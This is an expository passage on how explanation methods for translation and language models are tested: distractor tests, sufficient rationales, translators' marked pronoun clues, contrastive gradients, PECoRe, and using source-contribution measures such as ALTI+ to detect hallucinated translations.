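LIMSSE is Poerner and colleagues' variant of LIME that uses short pieces of the text as the altered inputs. Gradient × input beat the gradient norm on all three networks, whereas Li and colleagues found the opposite with their proxies. Poerner and colleagues suggest that the gradient norm fails because it doesn't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. This failure is especially damaging in hybrid documents, because most of the added sentences come from other classes and may well count against the predicted one. An unrelated sentence in a translation test would not necessarily count against the model's prediction.

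They prefer this test to human labels partly because a classifier may use valid evidence that people overlook. The surname *Kolstad* appeared 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics. One method highlighted the name as evidence for electronics, which was probably right, but the human annotator had not marked it. The hybrid documents also keep every sentence intact, unlike removal tests.

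The assumption behind the test doesn't always hold, because a positive review can contain a negative sentence, so a word from the right document may still be the wrong explanation. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the absolute scores. How the methods compare also depends on the task. LIMSSE was best on hybrid documents, but when a GRU had to predict whether a verb was singular or plural, LIMSSE ranked the subject first in 62% of cases, against 91% for DeepLIFT. LIMSSE samples at most six words at a time, so it can't detect longer dependencies.

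### A distractor test with a known clue

To test rationales for language models, Vafa and colleagues built texts in which one word is the obvious clue to the next word. A text might mention a flight to Japan, continue with an unrelated distractor about a dream, and end just before the model should predict *Tokyo*. They kept only texts for which the model made the same prediction with and without the distractor. A good rationale contains *Japan* and no words from the distractor.

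Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, repeated this test on a version of GPT-2 with 354 million parameters. They cut every method's highlights to the length of the greedy rationale for the same text:

| Method | Contains the clue | Contains no distractor word |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 100% | 66.7% |
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 59.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.7% | 50.3% |
| Gradient × input | 47.1% | 47.1% |
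| Attention, averaged over layers | 93.6% | 70.7% |
| Attention, last layer | 89.8% | 74.5% |
| Attention rollout | 35.7% | 93.0% |
| ReAGent | 93.0% | 71.0% |

Attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers, had the fewest distractor words but usually missed the clue, so avoiding the distractor is not enough. Greedy search always found the clue, so it passed both tests whenever it avoided the distractor, which was in 66.7% of cases. The separate percentages imply that ReAGent passed both in 64% to 71% of cases, and averaged attention in about the same range. The table therefore doesn't show that any of these three methods is better than the others.

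Greedy search included distractor words in a third of cases, surprisingly often for a method that looks for the smallest set, possibly because it never removes a word it has chosen. A distractor word that helps slightly at the start will stay in the set even if later words make it unnecessary, as word a does in the earlier example. Requiring all rationales to have the same length may also have put the other methods at a disadvantage. If the greedy rationale has six words, a method that ranks *Japan* first has to add five more words.

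Zhao and Shan's method, ReAGent, replaces random parts of the context with words suggested by a second language model, and raises the scores of the replaced words when the prediction becomes less probable. They report that it was more faithful than seven other methods across six language models, but they measured this with a soft removal test. Huang and Chan later criticized this kind of test for depending on the overall size of the scores, a fault the distractor test doesn't have.

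The distractor test has its own limits. In translation, a method could wrongly highlight *wir* for *accessible* and still pass, because *wir* is not in the unrelated sentence. Keeping only texts with unchanged predictions also doesn't rule out an effect from the distractor, since the probability of the predicted word could have shifted. The test is a particular problem for attention, which tends to accumulate on the final full stop when the decoder uses little of the source. If the unrelated sentence comes last, that full stop belongs to it, and the test would penalize an accurate report of the weights.

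A test can also plant a clue without a distractor. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) gives language models examples that fit two rules, plus one example that settles which rule is correct. For instance, turning two items into four could mean adding two or doubling, but an example that turns three into six leaves only doubling. An attribution method should highlight the deciding example if the model used it to answer correctly. The tasks are artificial because in realistic ones a model might answer from prior knowledge, and nobody would know which example mattered most.

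### More than one smallest set

The deciding example is sufficient only when compared with an earlier one, because turning three into six could also mean adding three. Any earlier example will do, so there are several smallest sufficient sets, all equally correct.

The same happens in "The mechanic said she had lost her keys". Either *mechanic* and *she* or *mechanic* and *her* may be enough to produce the feminine Spanish noun. Greedy search returns whichever pair it finds first, and a difference of 0.01 between the two pronouns may decide which one that is. A developer who sees only *mechanic* and *she* could easily conclude that the system ignored *her*, but the rationale is not evidence of that.

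Carter and colleagues deal with this by collecting several sets. After finding one, they mask all its words and search again, until the remaining text no longer supports the decision. One beer review contained three separate sets that each justified a positive prediction for aroma, though most reviews had only one or two. This wouldn't fully solve the problem with the mechanic, because masking the first set would remove *mechanic*, and the second search couldn't find the pair *mechanic* and *her*. Finding that pair would require letting the sets overlap, which makes the search much larger.

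It would also help to identify the words that appear in every sufficient set. If removing *mechanic* from the full sentence changes the predicted word, and no smaller selection of the other words restores it, then *mechanic* is in every sufficient set. *She* is not one of these words. A single removal test can show that a word is dispensable, because if the prediction stays the same, the remaining words form a sufficient set.

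*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) computes separate scores for necessity and sufficiency in a language model's written reasoning. In a three-step arithmetic problem, the necessary parts were mostly the numbers 4 and 30 and the answer, 120. The sufficiency scores also highlighted words about buying, spending and currency. This is only one example, but it shows that the two scores can highlight noticeably different words in the same text.

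Like the highlights from signed methods, sufficient sets tend to leave out words such as *nur* that count against the prediction. Carter and colleagues observed that the first words their backward search removed were generally such words.

### The fine-tuned model is a different model

Zhao and Shan object that greedy rationales may describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original one. They also think fine-tuning takes too much computation for large language models, so they ran the greedy search on only one of their six models.

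Carter and colleagues provide some evidence that the first objection matters. They trained a recurrent and a convolutional network on the same beer reviews and extracted sufficient sets from each. The sets from one network were typically not enough for the other to make the same decision. The same was true of two classifiers of handwritten digits, although they were similarly accurate. So two models can agree on most full inputs and still need different parts of them.

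A fine-tuned system should differ much less from its original than two separately trained networks differ from each other, since it starts with the original's parameters and trains only briefly. But learning to translate with missing words could change how it uses redundant ones. A system that had relied on *she* alone might learn to use *her* whenever *she* is missing. The search could then return *mechanic* and *her* as a rationale, although the original system never used *her*. Running the original system on the full sentence without *she* is a partial check. If the translation loses its feminine noun, the original needed *she*, and the rationale describes only the fine-tuned version.

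## Agreement with the clues people mark: pronouns and context

Besides testing whether a system needs *she* or *her*, one can ask people which words they would need to translate a pronoun. For pronouns, their answers are a better human standard than word alignment. In one film subtitle, someone asks "Have we got her report?" and the reply is "Yes, it's in the infirmary already." French translates *it* as *il* here because *rapport* ("report") is masculine. An annotator aligning words would link *il* only to *it*, even though the noun in the previous sentence determines the gender.

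### The words translators marked

In *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) asked 20 freelance English–French translators to choose between translations and highlight the words that helped them decide. Each translator received 400 English sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect French translation that differed in a single word, such as *il* instead of *elle*. They saw between zero and five preceding sentences in both languages. If several words were each enough to decide, they marked only the most useful ones. The resulting dataset, SCAT, covers about 14,000 translations of *it* and *they*.

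Without context, the translators chose the correct pronoun in 78.4% of cases. Accuracy rose to 90.6% with the previous English sentence, 93.0% with the previous French sentence, and 95.9% with five sentences in each language. Whether the text contained the antecedent (the noun phrase that the pronoun refers to) mattered even more, with accuracy at 96.0% when it did and 75.4% when it didn't. Translators marked French antecedents about three times as often as English ones, which makes sense because only the French noun shows its gender.

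The translators agreed on 91% of the answers but less on which words were the clues. The average F1 between two translators' marked words was 0.52, so an attribution method with an F1 of about 0.5 against one translator's marks would match them about as well as a second translator does.

### Attention compared with the marks

Yin and colleagues then trained a Transformer that receives the five previous sentences in both languages along with the current one. On 1,000 examples, they measured how much of the pronoun's attention fell on the marked words. They looked at cross-attention, encoder self-attention (where English words attend to other English words) and decoder self-attention (where the French pronoun attends to earlier French words).

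They also trained two versions of the system to attend to the marks, using 11,471 other examples. Both versions had an extra penalty in training, which grew as the pronoun's attention moved away from the marked words. One version had the penalty from the start, and the other first learned to translate without it. The table gives the share of attention on marked words in the best layer and head:

| Attention | Ordinary system | Marks from the start | Marks added later |
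|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Cross-attention | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Decoder self-attention | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Attention spread evenly over all words would give 0.04. In the ordinary system, the English pronoun attended strongly to the marked words, but the French one did not. A reader checking the French words in order of attention would need to check 13.5 on average to find a marked one, compared with 12.6 if attention were even. But the encoder may already have mixed information from *report* into the vector at *it*, so the low figures don't prove that the system ignored the antecedent.

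Training on the marks raised the F-measure for ambiguous pronouns from 0.36 to 0.42 when the marks were used from the start, and to 0.48 when they were added later. For other words it stayed at 0.44. BLEU barely reflects the improvement because pronouns are a small part of the text. It rose from 33.5 to 33.9 with marks from the start and fell to 32.3 with marks added later.

To find out whether the systems relied on the marked words, Yin and colleagues masked different parts of the context and measured how often each system preferred the correct pronoun:

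| Masked words | Ordinary system | Marks from the start | Marks added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Marked words | 75.1% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| A random tenth of the context | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| All context | 65.3% | 67.1% | 68.7% |

The ordinary system lost 7.4 points without the marked words and 6.5 without random ones. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the system does not use the relevant context. That seems a little harsh, because the random mask probably hid more than twice as many words, yet the system lost slightly fewer points. The figure of 0.04 for even attention implies that only about 4% of the words were marked.

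The version with marks added later lost 31.7 points, so the training changed what the system relied on, not only where its attention went. This version also did worse without the marked words than without any context, perhaps because the remaining nouns misled it. But this training, like the attention training of Moradi and colleagues, produces a new system.

The marks are limited too, because the translators were choosing between two finished translations. Yin and colleagues point out that people producing a translation themselves might look more at the source.

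### Why *elle* and not *il*?

The translators also explained only the choice between two pronouns, whereas most attribution methods explain the choice of *elle* from the whole vocabulary. Much of the evidence for *elle* supports *il* equally well.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, remove this shared evidence by naming an alternative, called the foil, and taking the gradient of the difference between the two scores:

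g* = ∂[q(*elle*) − q(*il*)] / ∂w,

where q is the system's output score for a word and w is the embedding of an input word. The sum of the absolute values of g* is the contrastive gradient norm, and its dot product with w is the contrastive gradient × input. One can also blank the word and measure how much the difference between the two scores falls.

For example, "I bought a lamp for the kitchen. It works well." becomes *J'ai acheté une lampe pour la cuisine. Elle fonctionne bien.* Gradient × input might give these (invented) scores when the system predicts *Elle*:

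| Input word | For *elle* | For *il* | For *elle* rather than *il* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *It* | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| *lamp* | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| *lampe* | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| *cuisine* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The ordinary explanation highlights *It*, as a word alignment would. The contrastive explanation highlights *lampe* and does not highlight *It*. Both are correct, but only the contrastive one explains the gender.

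For gradient × input and removal, the contrastive score is the difference between the two ordinary scores. This doesn't hold for the gradient norm. If the gradients are (2, 1) for *elle* and (2, −1) for *il*, both norms are 3, so their difference is 0, but the difference between the gradients is (0, 2), which has a norm of 2. The contrastive norm also stays the same if *elle* and *il* swap places, so it can't show which pronoun a word favoured.

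Yin and Neubig give a real example of a system translating "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today" into French. The English *vase* influenced the prediction of *il* both when they asked why the system chose *il* and when they asked why it chose *il* instead of *elle*. With the second question, the French *nouveau vase* ("new vase"), in which both words are masculine, also stood out.

For translation, they offer only examples like this one. They took their measurements on language models, using sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself", where *Katherine* rules out *himself*. With GPT-2, the ordinary gradient norm placed an average of 1.38 other words above the clue, which is worse than the 0.71 for random scores. The contrastive gradient norm placed 0.47 above it. When words were scored by removing them, the contrastive question lowered the average from 0.56 to 0.09.

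Contrastive scores sometimes agree less well with the marked clues than ordinary scores do. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the clue is *this*, which rules out *mice*. On such sentences, ordinary gradient × input ranked an average of only 0.03 other words above the clue, while the contrastive version ranked 2.04 above it. But ordinary gradient × input usually favours the word just before the prediction, which is the clue in these sentences, so its better result may be due more to position than to grammar.

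Yin and Neubig also had ten graduate students guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The improvement is small, but it suggests that explaining why the model predicted one word rather than another is also more useful to people than explaining the prediction alone.

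Subtracting probabilities instead of output scores can fail to isolate the choice between two pronouns. Suppose *elle* has a probability of 0.90 and *il* 0.02. Blanking one word lowers these to 0.45 and 0.01, so the difference falls by 0.44, although *elle* is still 45 times as probable as *il*. Blanking another word changes them to 0.80 and 0.12, so the difference falls by only 0.20, but *elle* is now less than seven times as probable. Subtracting probabilities therefore ranks the first word higher, even though only the second affected the choice of gender. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), which develops contrastive explanations for speech translation, also rejects the widely used difference score as not truly contrastive. Subtracting the scores before the system converts them into probabilities avoids the problem in this example, because that difference depends only on the ratio of the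 two probabilities.

### Finding the words that depend on context

All these comparisons start with a pronoun chosen by a researcher. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduces PECoRe, which instead first finds the target words that depend on context and then looks for the context words that influenced them.

To find the target words, PECoRe has the system translate a sentence with its context, producing for example *Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?* ("Are they at the hotel?"). It then forces the system through the same translation without the context and compares the probabilities at each step. The measure that worked best overall was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

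D = Σ P_with(y) × log [P_with(y) / P_without(y)],

where the sum covers every word y in the vocabulary. Suppose *elles* has a probability of 0.8 with context and 0.2 without, *ils* has 0.1 and 0.7, and all other words stay the same. Then D is 0.8 log 4 + 0.1 log(1/7), or about 0.91. For a word like *à*, whose probability hardly changes, D would be close to 0. In the main tests, PECoRe selects words that score more than one standard deviation above the average for the example.

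PECoRe then scores the context words for each selected target word, for instance by the gradient norm of D. This resembles a contrastive explanation, because the gradient of each candidate's probability is weighted by log(P_with / P_without). In the example, the weight is 1.39 for *elles*, −1.95 for *ils* and 0 for everything else, so the scores roughly explain why the system chose *elles* rather than *ils*. Sarti and colleagues also tried the simpler difference P_with(*elles*) − P_without(*elles*). As written, the second term doesn't depend on the context words, so the gradients for those words are the same as with P_with(*elles*) alone.

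They tested PECoRe on 250 carefully checked examples from SCAT and 400 handmade ones, half about pronouns and half about ambiguous words such as *bow*. They fine-tuned three systems to use context and counted how often each produced the correct word. The larger of the two OpusMT systems did so in 83% of the SCAT examples, but needed the context to do so in only 58%. The figures were 68% and 31% for the handmade pronoun examples, and 38% and 10% for the ambiguous words.

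The remaining correct answers match the system's tendencies, such as using masculine pronouns by default. They are right for the wrong reason, so highlighting the antecedent would be plausible but probably unfaithful.

The divergence identified the context-dependent words at least as well as measures that use only the probability of the chosen word. The share of the gradient that fell on the context identified them poorly, so a word can draw heavily on the context without depending on it for its form. The two gradient scores found the clues most reliably across the two datasets, though results varied greatly between examples. The performance of attention from the best-matching head fell the most when PECoRe's selection of target words replaced the human one.

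Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the human marks. PECoRe selected words like *vous* and *toi*, the formal and informal *you*, which the system had matched to the formality of earlier French sentences. SCAT's annotations cover only the gender of *it* and *they*, so selecting words like *vous* and *toi* counted as a mistake.

Sarti and colleagues also applied PECoRe to Wikipedia text in which no one had marked the clues. In one passage, a mob of market women forces "the terrified King and Madam Elizabeth" back to Paris. The next sentence begins "In a carriage, they traveled back", and the system translated *they* as the feminine *elles*, although a king and a woman together require *ils*. PECoRe traced *elles* to the market women, who convincingly explain the mistake even though no translator would mark them as the reason for the pronoun.

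### Gender cues in recent studies

Having people mark clues is expensive, so it helps if software can do it. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) measured how much attribution three kinds of system gave to antecedents, and found similar trends whether people or software had marked them. Marking only one antecedent can still penalize a system that uses another mention of the same noun.

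Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025), in *What Triggers my Model?*, compared contrastive attributions with the words that shape people's perception of a person's gender, and found a "noticeable overlap". The 2026 conference version of *What Triggers My Model?* describes the study as exploratory. The English sentences in the study leave the person's gender open, so neither people nor systems have a correct choice to explain. If both associate nurses with women, both may point to *nurse*, and the overlap could come from that shared stereotype. This would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't show that the system understood the sentence.

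*Inseq* (2023) shows how strong such associations can be. The Turkish pronoun *o* doesn't show gender, and the system chose *she* in only 5 of 49 English translations of sentences about occupations. The occupation was presumably the main clue, so highlighting it could accurately show what the system relied on.

In speech translation, the speaker's voice can also be a clue. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined words whose gender depends on the speaker, such as the Spanish for *grateful* in "I am grateful". In one type of system, a word referring to the speaker, such as *I*, had the highest score in only 14.3% of the Spanish examples, 12.1% of the French and 20.1% of the Italian, even though such words link the gendered word to the speaker.

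### A bad explanation or the wrong reason?

A low figure like this could mean that the attribution method missed the clue or that the system didn't use it. Changing the words can show which happened, whereas comparing highlights with human marks can't. Suppose that, in the example about the lamp, a method highlights *cuisine* ("kitchen") to explain *Elle*, while translators mark *lampe*. Both nouns are feminine, so either could have produced *Elle*. An experimenter could replace *une lampe* with the masculine *un radiateur* ("a radiator"), and separately replace *la cuisine* with the masculine *le salon* ("the living room"), making matching changes in the English.

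| Pronoun changes with *radiateur*? | Pronoun changes with *salon*? | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The system used *lampe*, and the explanation is bad |
| No | Yes | The explanation is good, and the system was right for the wrong reason |
| Yes | Yes | The system used both nouns, and the explanation is incomplete |
| No | No | The gender came from elsewhere, or either noun is enough |

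Changing both nouns at once would help to separate the two possibilities in the last row. Comparing the probabilities of *elle* and *il*, and not just the chosen pronoun, would also be worthwhile. Unlike masking, these replacements leave ordinary sentences, but each new noun may bring other differences, so several replacements are safer than one. Yin and colleagues ran a similar test by masking the marked words. They did not separately mask the words with the most attention, so their test shows how much the systems relied on the marked words but not whether the attention was a good explanation.

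Manna and colleagues swapped *he* and *she* in a large set of sentences to test whether translation systems use the pronoun, the clue people mark, to choose gender. One of their systems, mBART, gave the correct gender in 76.6% of sentences that fit a stereotype and 54.0% of those that went against one, but it got both versions right in only 38.45% of pairs. In many of its correct translations, then, the pronoun did not decide the gender, so a map that gave the pronoun a low score might well be right.

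*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) uses such pairs to choose cases, examining attention to feminine pronouns only where the system translated both versions correctly. This is a sensible precaution because the pronoun is then known to affect the translation, so a method that misses it has probably failed.

Researchers can also change the attention itself. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, build on a technique that sets how much attention a head gives to a clue and divides the remainder among the other tokens in their original proportions. The head's attention to the clue was necessary if accuracy falls when the clue gets only 1%, and more attention to it is helpful if accuracy rises when it gets 99%.

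Large models have too many heads to test each one on every clue. Maka and colleagues therefore use the gradients of the attention weights to pick promising heads, which cuts the computation by more than 96%. Across four language models and four language directions, they found that the average attention a head gives to a clue does not necessarily relate to the model's performance. They suggest that several heads can perform the same function. If so, a model may perform just as well without a head that attends closely to the antecedent.

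## Measuring how much of a translation comes from the source: hallucination detection

Translation systems occasionally produce a hallucination, a fluent sentence that has little or nothing to do with the source. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that translates a sentence about the view from a window as "The staff were very friendly and helpful". Hallucinations offer another way to judge attribution methods, because a useful explanation should reveal that a translation is detached from its source. The test compares the total score of all the source words with the total for the prefix.

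### What counts as a hallucination

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) introduced a dataset that several later studies use. A German–English Transformer translated 1.8 million sentences that were not in its training data. Ten detection methods picked out suspicious translations, and professional annotators labelled 3,415 of them. They found 323 hallucinations and 1,044 less severe errors, and judged the rest correct. A hallucination is fully detached if the source supports none of its content, and strongly detached if the source does not support a significant part of it. Oscillatory hallucinations repeat words or phrases for no reason.

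Hallucinations are hard to distinguish from ordinary mistranslations. For a later dataset, *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) told annotators to ask whether a source word and a target word were related in meaning, or whether they could at least think of a reasonable explanation for how one led to the other. By this standard, translating *verfügbar* as "visible" would be a mistranslation, and translating it as "Tuesday" would be a hallucination.

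### Sharing a fixed total between source and prefix

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the two totals with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method treats the output score of the top-ranked word as a total of 1 and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share among its inputs, so every step preserves the total. At each decoder layer some of it passes to the encoder, and at the end

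R(source) + R(prefix) = 1.

For an ordinary layer, and leaving out the constant that the layer may add, the rule is

R_{i←j} = R_j × z⁺_ij / (z⁺_1j + … + z⁺_nj),

where R_j is the share that unit j has to divide, z_ij is what input i adds to that unit, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If a unit has a share of 0.6 and its three inputs add 3, 1 and −2, they get 0.45, 0.15 and 0.

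A fixed total makes the scores easy to read, but it doesn't guarantee that the total is divided correctly. Voita and colleagues also tried a version that gives negative values equal weight, but rejected it because the resulting maps did not look reasonable, which is a judgement of plausibility. In the version they kept, evidence against a word, such as the evidence of *nur* against *should*, gets no share of its own.

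They applied the method to English–French Transformers, using sets of 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The first target word depends entirely on the source, because there is no prefix yet. The source's share then falls as the prefix grows, and drops sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. This agrees well with the 2019 experiment by Moradi and colleagues, in which altering the attention weights usually did not change that marker.

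The source's share was higher when the system continued its own translation than when it continued a human one. When Voita and colleagues supplied the beginning of an unrelated French sentence instead, the share fell at every position, even after a single wrong token. It fell less in a system trained with minimum risk training, which scores the system's own complete translations. Earlier research had found that this training reduces hallucinations, so the result is indirect evidence that the measure is valid.

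Systems trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, relied more on the source and concentrated their scores on fewer source words. Within a single training run, the source's share first fell while the scores became more concentrated, then rose while they spread out again. The share then changed direction once more, but only changed a little. The scores were close to their final values after about 20,000 batches.

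### ALTI+ step by step

Relevance propagation takes a lot of computation. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, propose a cheaper method called ALTI+, which works from the vectors that the network computes anyway:

1. Write the output vector of each attention step as a sum of vectors, one for each input position. The step also carries forward the position's own previous vector, which counts towards that position.
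2. Measure the distance between each of these vectors and the output by adding up the absolute differences between their entries.
3. Subtract each distance from the size of the output (the sum of its absolute entries), replace negative results with zero, and divide by their total to get shares.
4. Multiply the tables of shares from successive encoder layers. This shows how much of each source word is in each vector that the decoder receives.
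5. In each decoder layer, divide the result between what comes directly from the encoder and what comes from the decoder's own lower layers, and trace the second part further down.

For example, suppose the output (4, 2) is the sum of (4, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, −1). The output has size 6, and the three vectors are at distances 1, 3 and 8 from it. Subtracting each distance from 6 gives 5, 3 and −2. The negative value is set to 0, so the shares are 62.5%, 37.5% and 0. The vector norms of Kobayashi and colleagues would give the third vector a positive score, although it points away from the output.

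The decoder calculation tracks how much of each layer's output comes from the source and how much from the prefix. Suppose the vectors leaving the first decoder layer are 40% source and 60% prefix, and the second layer takes 30% directly from the encoder and 70% from those vectors. The source's share is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58, and the prefix's is 0.42. Doing this for each source word separately gives a column of an attribution map.

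Ferrando and colleagues found that the encoder's final vector at a position took 41% of its content from the word at that position in a German–English system and 47% in a larger multilingual one, so in both systems more than half came from other words.

They also compared the cross-attention shares in the fifth of six decoder layers with human word alignments. The AER was 38.8, better than for attention weights or vector norms, about the same as Ferrando and Costa-jussà had obtained by masking the final tokens, and slightly worse than for smoothed gradients on a Transformer. But this score comes from a single layer, so it doesn't test the combined map.

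In almost every layer, the prefix's share was larger when the end-of-sentence marker received more attention. That supports the earlier idea that attention goes to the marker when the decoder needs little from the source. Relevance propagation, by contrast, had given the source's end marker more influence than any other source token. The results may be compatible, since the systems and languages differed and the cross-attention shares cover only one layer at a time, but a source share evidently depends on how it is calculated.

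ALTI+ stops before the network turns its last vector into probabilities, so its scores, like attention weights, are the same for every candidate word.

To study hallucinations, Ferrando and colleagues inserted a marker for an unknown word into the prefix. They counted a translation as a hallucination if the marker lowered its BLEU from at least 20 to at most 3. The source's share was much lower in these cases. But because they induced the errors by damaging the prefix, the result is weak evidence about hallucinations that arise on their own.

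### A low source share as a detector

In 2022, Dale and colleagues ran the more natural test on the annotated German–English translations. They averaged the source's share over all the words in each translation and treated a low average as a warning of hallucination.

For comparison, they used the average log-probability of the translated words, which also comes from the translation system. The other detectors were external models. COMET-QE estimates translation quality without a reference, LASER and LaBSE measure how similar two sentences are across languages, and XNLI estimates whether each sentence implies the other.

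The table gives two measures, both as percentages. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one, so 50 is chance level. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC, fully detached | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations |
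|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source share (ALTI+) | 98.7 | 84.9 | 67.4 | 12.5 |
| Log-probability | 93.5 | 83.0 | 31.0 | 13.9 |
| LaBSE | 98.5 | 91.7 | 70.3 | 25.9 |
| XNLI | 98.7 | 90.9 | 60.4 | 24.1 |
| LASER | 91.2 | 79.4 | 20.8 | 14.4 |
| COMET-QE | 66.1 | 70.2 | 6.0 | 14.2 |

The source share detected fully detached translations with more than twice the precision of log-probability, and did about as well as the best external models. This is the best evidence that ALTI+ measures a real property of the system.

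The source share was much less useful for detecting hallucinations of all kinds. Its precision was 12.5%, while flagging every translation would have given 9.5%, the percentage of translations that were hallucinations. Dale and colleagues suggest that this is because the share is averaged over the whole translation. If it is 0.6 in the correct half of a translation and 0.3 in the invented half, the average is 0.45, which may not look unusual. They also found that the scores of strongly detached translations formed two groups, one similar to the scores of full hallucinations and the other to those of ordinary errors.

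LaBSE did best overall without any access to the translation system. It would give a translation the same score if a person had written it, so it cannot explain why the system hallucinated. Alignment software raised a similar problem for AER. Someone who only wants to catch bad translations should probably use LaBSE where it covers the languages, but its success doesn't count against ALTI+ as an explanation.

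Dale and colleagues then used the scores to repair translations. They switched off some of the system's units at random to produce several alternative translations for each of 200 sentences, and each method picked the one it rated highest. In a new human evaluation, 20% of the original translations were correct, compared with 49% after selection by source share, 54% with COMET-QE and 56% with LaBSE. All three methods reduced hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

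### Hallucinations that depend on the source

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, found that the source's share can rise slightly when a model hallucinates. They altered English sentences by misspelling words, capitalizing them or inserting a token at the start, and collected 2,200 cases in which the Chinese translation changed completely. The source's share, measured by relevance propagation, was about 0.1 higher in these hallucinations than in the original translations.

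But the source's share fell on fewer words, mostly near the beginning of the sentence, and its distribution hardly changed from one target word to the next. In a normal translation, *wir* might have 0.9 of the source's share for *we* and *verfügbar* 0.1, with the reverse for *accessible*. The cosine between the columns for these two target words is 0.22. If the second column were (0.8, 0.2), the cosine would be 0.99, and the map would be almost static.

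Xu and colleagues trained a tiny classifier on these patterns and tested it on translations of unaltered text, which people had labelled. The table gives the AUC:

| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patterns | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| Relevance patterns without the static measure | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| The same patterns in attention weights | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| Translation probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |
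| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| LASER | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| Multilingual model trained on artificial hallucinations | 45.6 | 93.3 |

Translation probability was useless for detecting hallucinations in Xu and colleagues' tests, although Dale and colleagues found it fairly good. Xu and colleagues tested on legislation and talks, which were unlike the systems' training data, and noticed that faithful translations with rare words could have low probabilities.

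These results don't strictly contradict those for ALTI+, because the attribution methods, languages and hallucinations all differed. Running both methods on the same translations would show whether the disagreement comes from the method. There is also good reason to expect some hallucinations to have a high source share. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) linked hallucinations from altered inputs to rare training examples, which Transformers tend to memorize. If two source words trigger a memorized sentence, those words caused the translation even though its meaning is unrelated to the source.

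A faithful method should give the source a high share in such a case, so a detector that looks for low shares would miss the hallucination. The test therefore assumes that when a translation is unrelated to the source in meaning, the system also computed it independently of the source. This is probably true of many hallucinations, but where it is false, a faithful method can fail the test.

### Eighteen translation directions

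Dale and colleagues built HalOmi partly because earlier conclusions were based on few language pairs. One multilingual system translated in 18 directions, including to and from Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, and professional translators marked the hallucinated and omitted words.

Most of the earlier rankings did not hold. Averaged over the directions, log-probability was the most stable of the earlier studies' methods at detecting hallucinated sentences, ahead of ALTI+ and LaBSE. Most external models did much worse on the low-resource languages, for which they had probably seen little text. But BLASER-QE, a newer similarity model that covers many languages, matched the best methods on high-resource pairs and beat them on the others.

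An attention-based detector did even worse. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) proposes flagging a translation if its attention map is far from those of good translations. This had worked well on the German–English data, but on HalOmi it was close to chance for hallucinations. In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) examined all six decoder layers on the German–English data. Four layers carried most of the signal, while in another the signal was reversed for the subtler hallucinations. On summaries, the approach reached a balanced accuracy of only about 57% (chance is 50%). They conclude that it is reliable when the system stops using the source, but not when the error arises after the attention step.

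ALTI+ did better on individual words. The source's share for each word identified invented words better than log-probability did, and combining the two worked better still. This fits the idea that averaging had hidden the invented parts. In one Spanish translation, the annotators marked *de Representantes* as an addition to "Speaker of the House", but the average source share was 0.64, the same as in one of the correct translations.

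Reversing the calculation also measures how much the translation used each source word. This was the best way to detect omissions, which is a harder version of finding untranslated words, a task He and colleagues had tried with integrated gradients.

HalOmi also includes a check that needs no attribution method. It compares a word's log-probability given the real source with its log-probability given an empty one, keeping the prefix the same. The difference is 0.12 for *to* if its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8 without the source, and 4.4 for *accessible* if its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.01. For high-resource languages, this comparison detected hallucinated words better than ordinary log-probability.

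### A correct total with the wrong words

All these tests use the source's total share or how that share is distributed, so they can't establish that the right source word ranks highest. Suppose the source's true share for *accessible* is 0.7. One method gives 0.6 to *verfügbar* and 0.1 to *wir*, and another 0.1 to *verfügbar* and 0.6 to *wir*. A detector based on the total treats the two explanations as equal, but only the first would help a developer.

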